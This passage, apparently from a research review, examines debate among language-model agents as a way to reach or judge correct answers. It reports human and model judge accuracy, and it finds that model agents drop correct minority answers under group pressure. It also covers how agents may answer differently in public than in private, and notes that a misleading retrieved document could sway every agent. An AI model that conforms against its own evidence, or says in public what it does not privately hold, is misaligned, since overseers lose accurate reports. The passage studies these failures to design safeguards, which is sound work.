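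A verdict from a judge who is right 57.6% of the time is still weak evidence. If the judge does equally well with either statement, the likelihood ratio of a verdict is 57.6 / 42.4, or about 1.4. Accuracy was low partly because the study deliberately recruited mistaken judges, so it is better evidence that debate can correct people than that it makes them reliable. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but the rise in accuracy there, from 50.6% to 58.4%, had a p-value of 1.0 and could easily be chance.

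The model judges gave mixed results. When they were not told what to believe beforehand, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% before the debate to 90.4% after it (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (p = 0.068). The paper's title is too sweeping, since at least one weaker model did correct its judgments. Both models were also far more accurate before the debate than the human judges were after it, so they had less room to improve and more room to get worse.

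Adding judges improved accuracy more for humans than for models. A weighted vote among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while no group procedure significantly improved the accuracy of model judges. When copies of one model discussed the verdict, a correct minority gave up its answer more often than a wrong minority adopted the right one, even when the correct minority was more confident. In panels of different models, a wrong minority switched more often than a correct one. Letting judges talk can therefore bring back the social pressure that separating debaters from judges was meant to avoid.

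### Safeguards and their costs

The easiest safeguard is to save each agent's answer before discussion begins. Many debate systems already collect these answers, so keeping them requires no extra model calls. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to do so. In the 3,211 failed debates it analyzes, reasoning errors were most common in the first round, while consensus errors increased in the second, when agents first saw each other's replies. Correct minority answers often disappeared instead of spreading.

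Zhu and colleagues' results support the same safeguard, since a vote without debate usually beat plain debate. But a system that uses only the first answers loses any gains from discussion, which produced most of the correct solutions in Wu and colleagues' puzzles. It makes more sense to keep the votes from both before and after discussion, and to check further when they differ greatly.

Private answers after discussion can show whether that difference comes from compliance. Five agents that answer once and then discuss for two rounds need 15 calls. Asking each agent for a private answer adds five calls if done only at the end, or ten if done after each round of discussion. These calls are also among the longest, because each includes the transcript. Several studies have used private answers to measure compliance, but only Mansuri and colleagues put them back into the discussion, with little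 benefit for newer models. Private answers also cannot undo private acceptance, which was common in Huang and colleagues' chats.

Disclosure goes further by showing the agents one another's private answers. This helped the agents in Sheshanarayana and colleagues' study, whose private majority was usually right. Where most agents start out wrong, though, disclosure could just as easily mislead the rest. It also needs another round of calls, and an agent whose prompt says that its answer will be disclosed may answer privately as it would in public. The experiments here have not tested this. A system that discloses answers without saying so beforehand would avoid the problem only if later prompts didn't mention the practice.

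A system can also separate advocates from voters, so that agents with an assigned side never vote. This removes votes that carry no information about the agent's private answer. It requires at least one more agent, and the decision then depends on what the voters already believe and how easily they are misled. Carro and colleagues tested this arrangement against a single adviser, but not against a debate in which the advocates also vote. Researchers could test this by comparing the advocates' votes with those of fresh copies of the model on the same transcripts. The advocates would also need to keep to their roles, which Dietrich's charitable advocate mostly failed to do.

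In Pitre and colleagues' study, access to evidence had a larger effect than any change to the structure of the group. On two sets of questions that require facts from several documents, a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing a team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Even successful debates usually contained errors, so a wrong statement need not ruin the result if an agent can check it. However, searching adds calls and text to every debate, and a misleading document could persuade all the agents.
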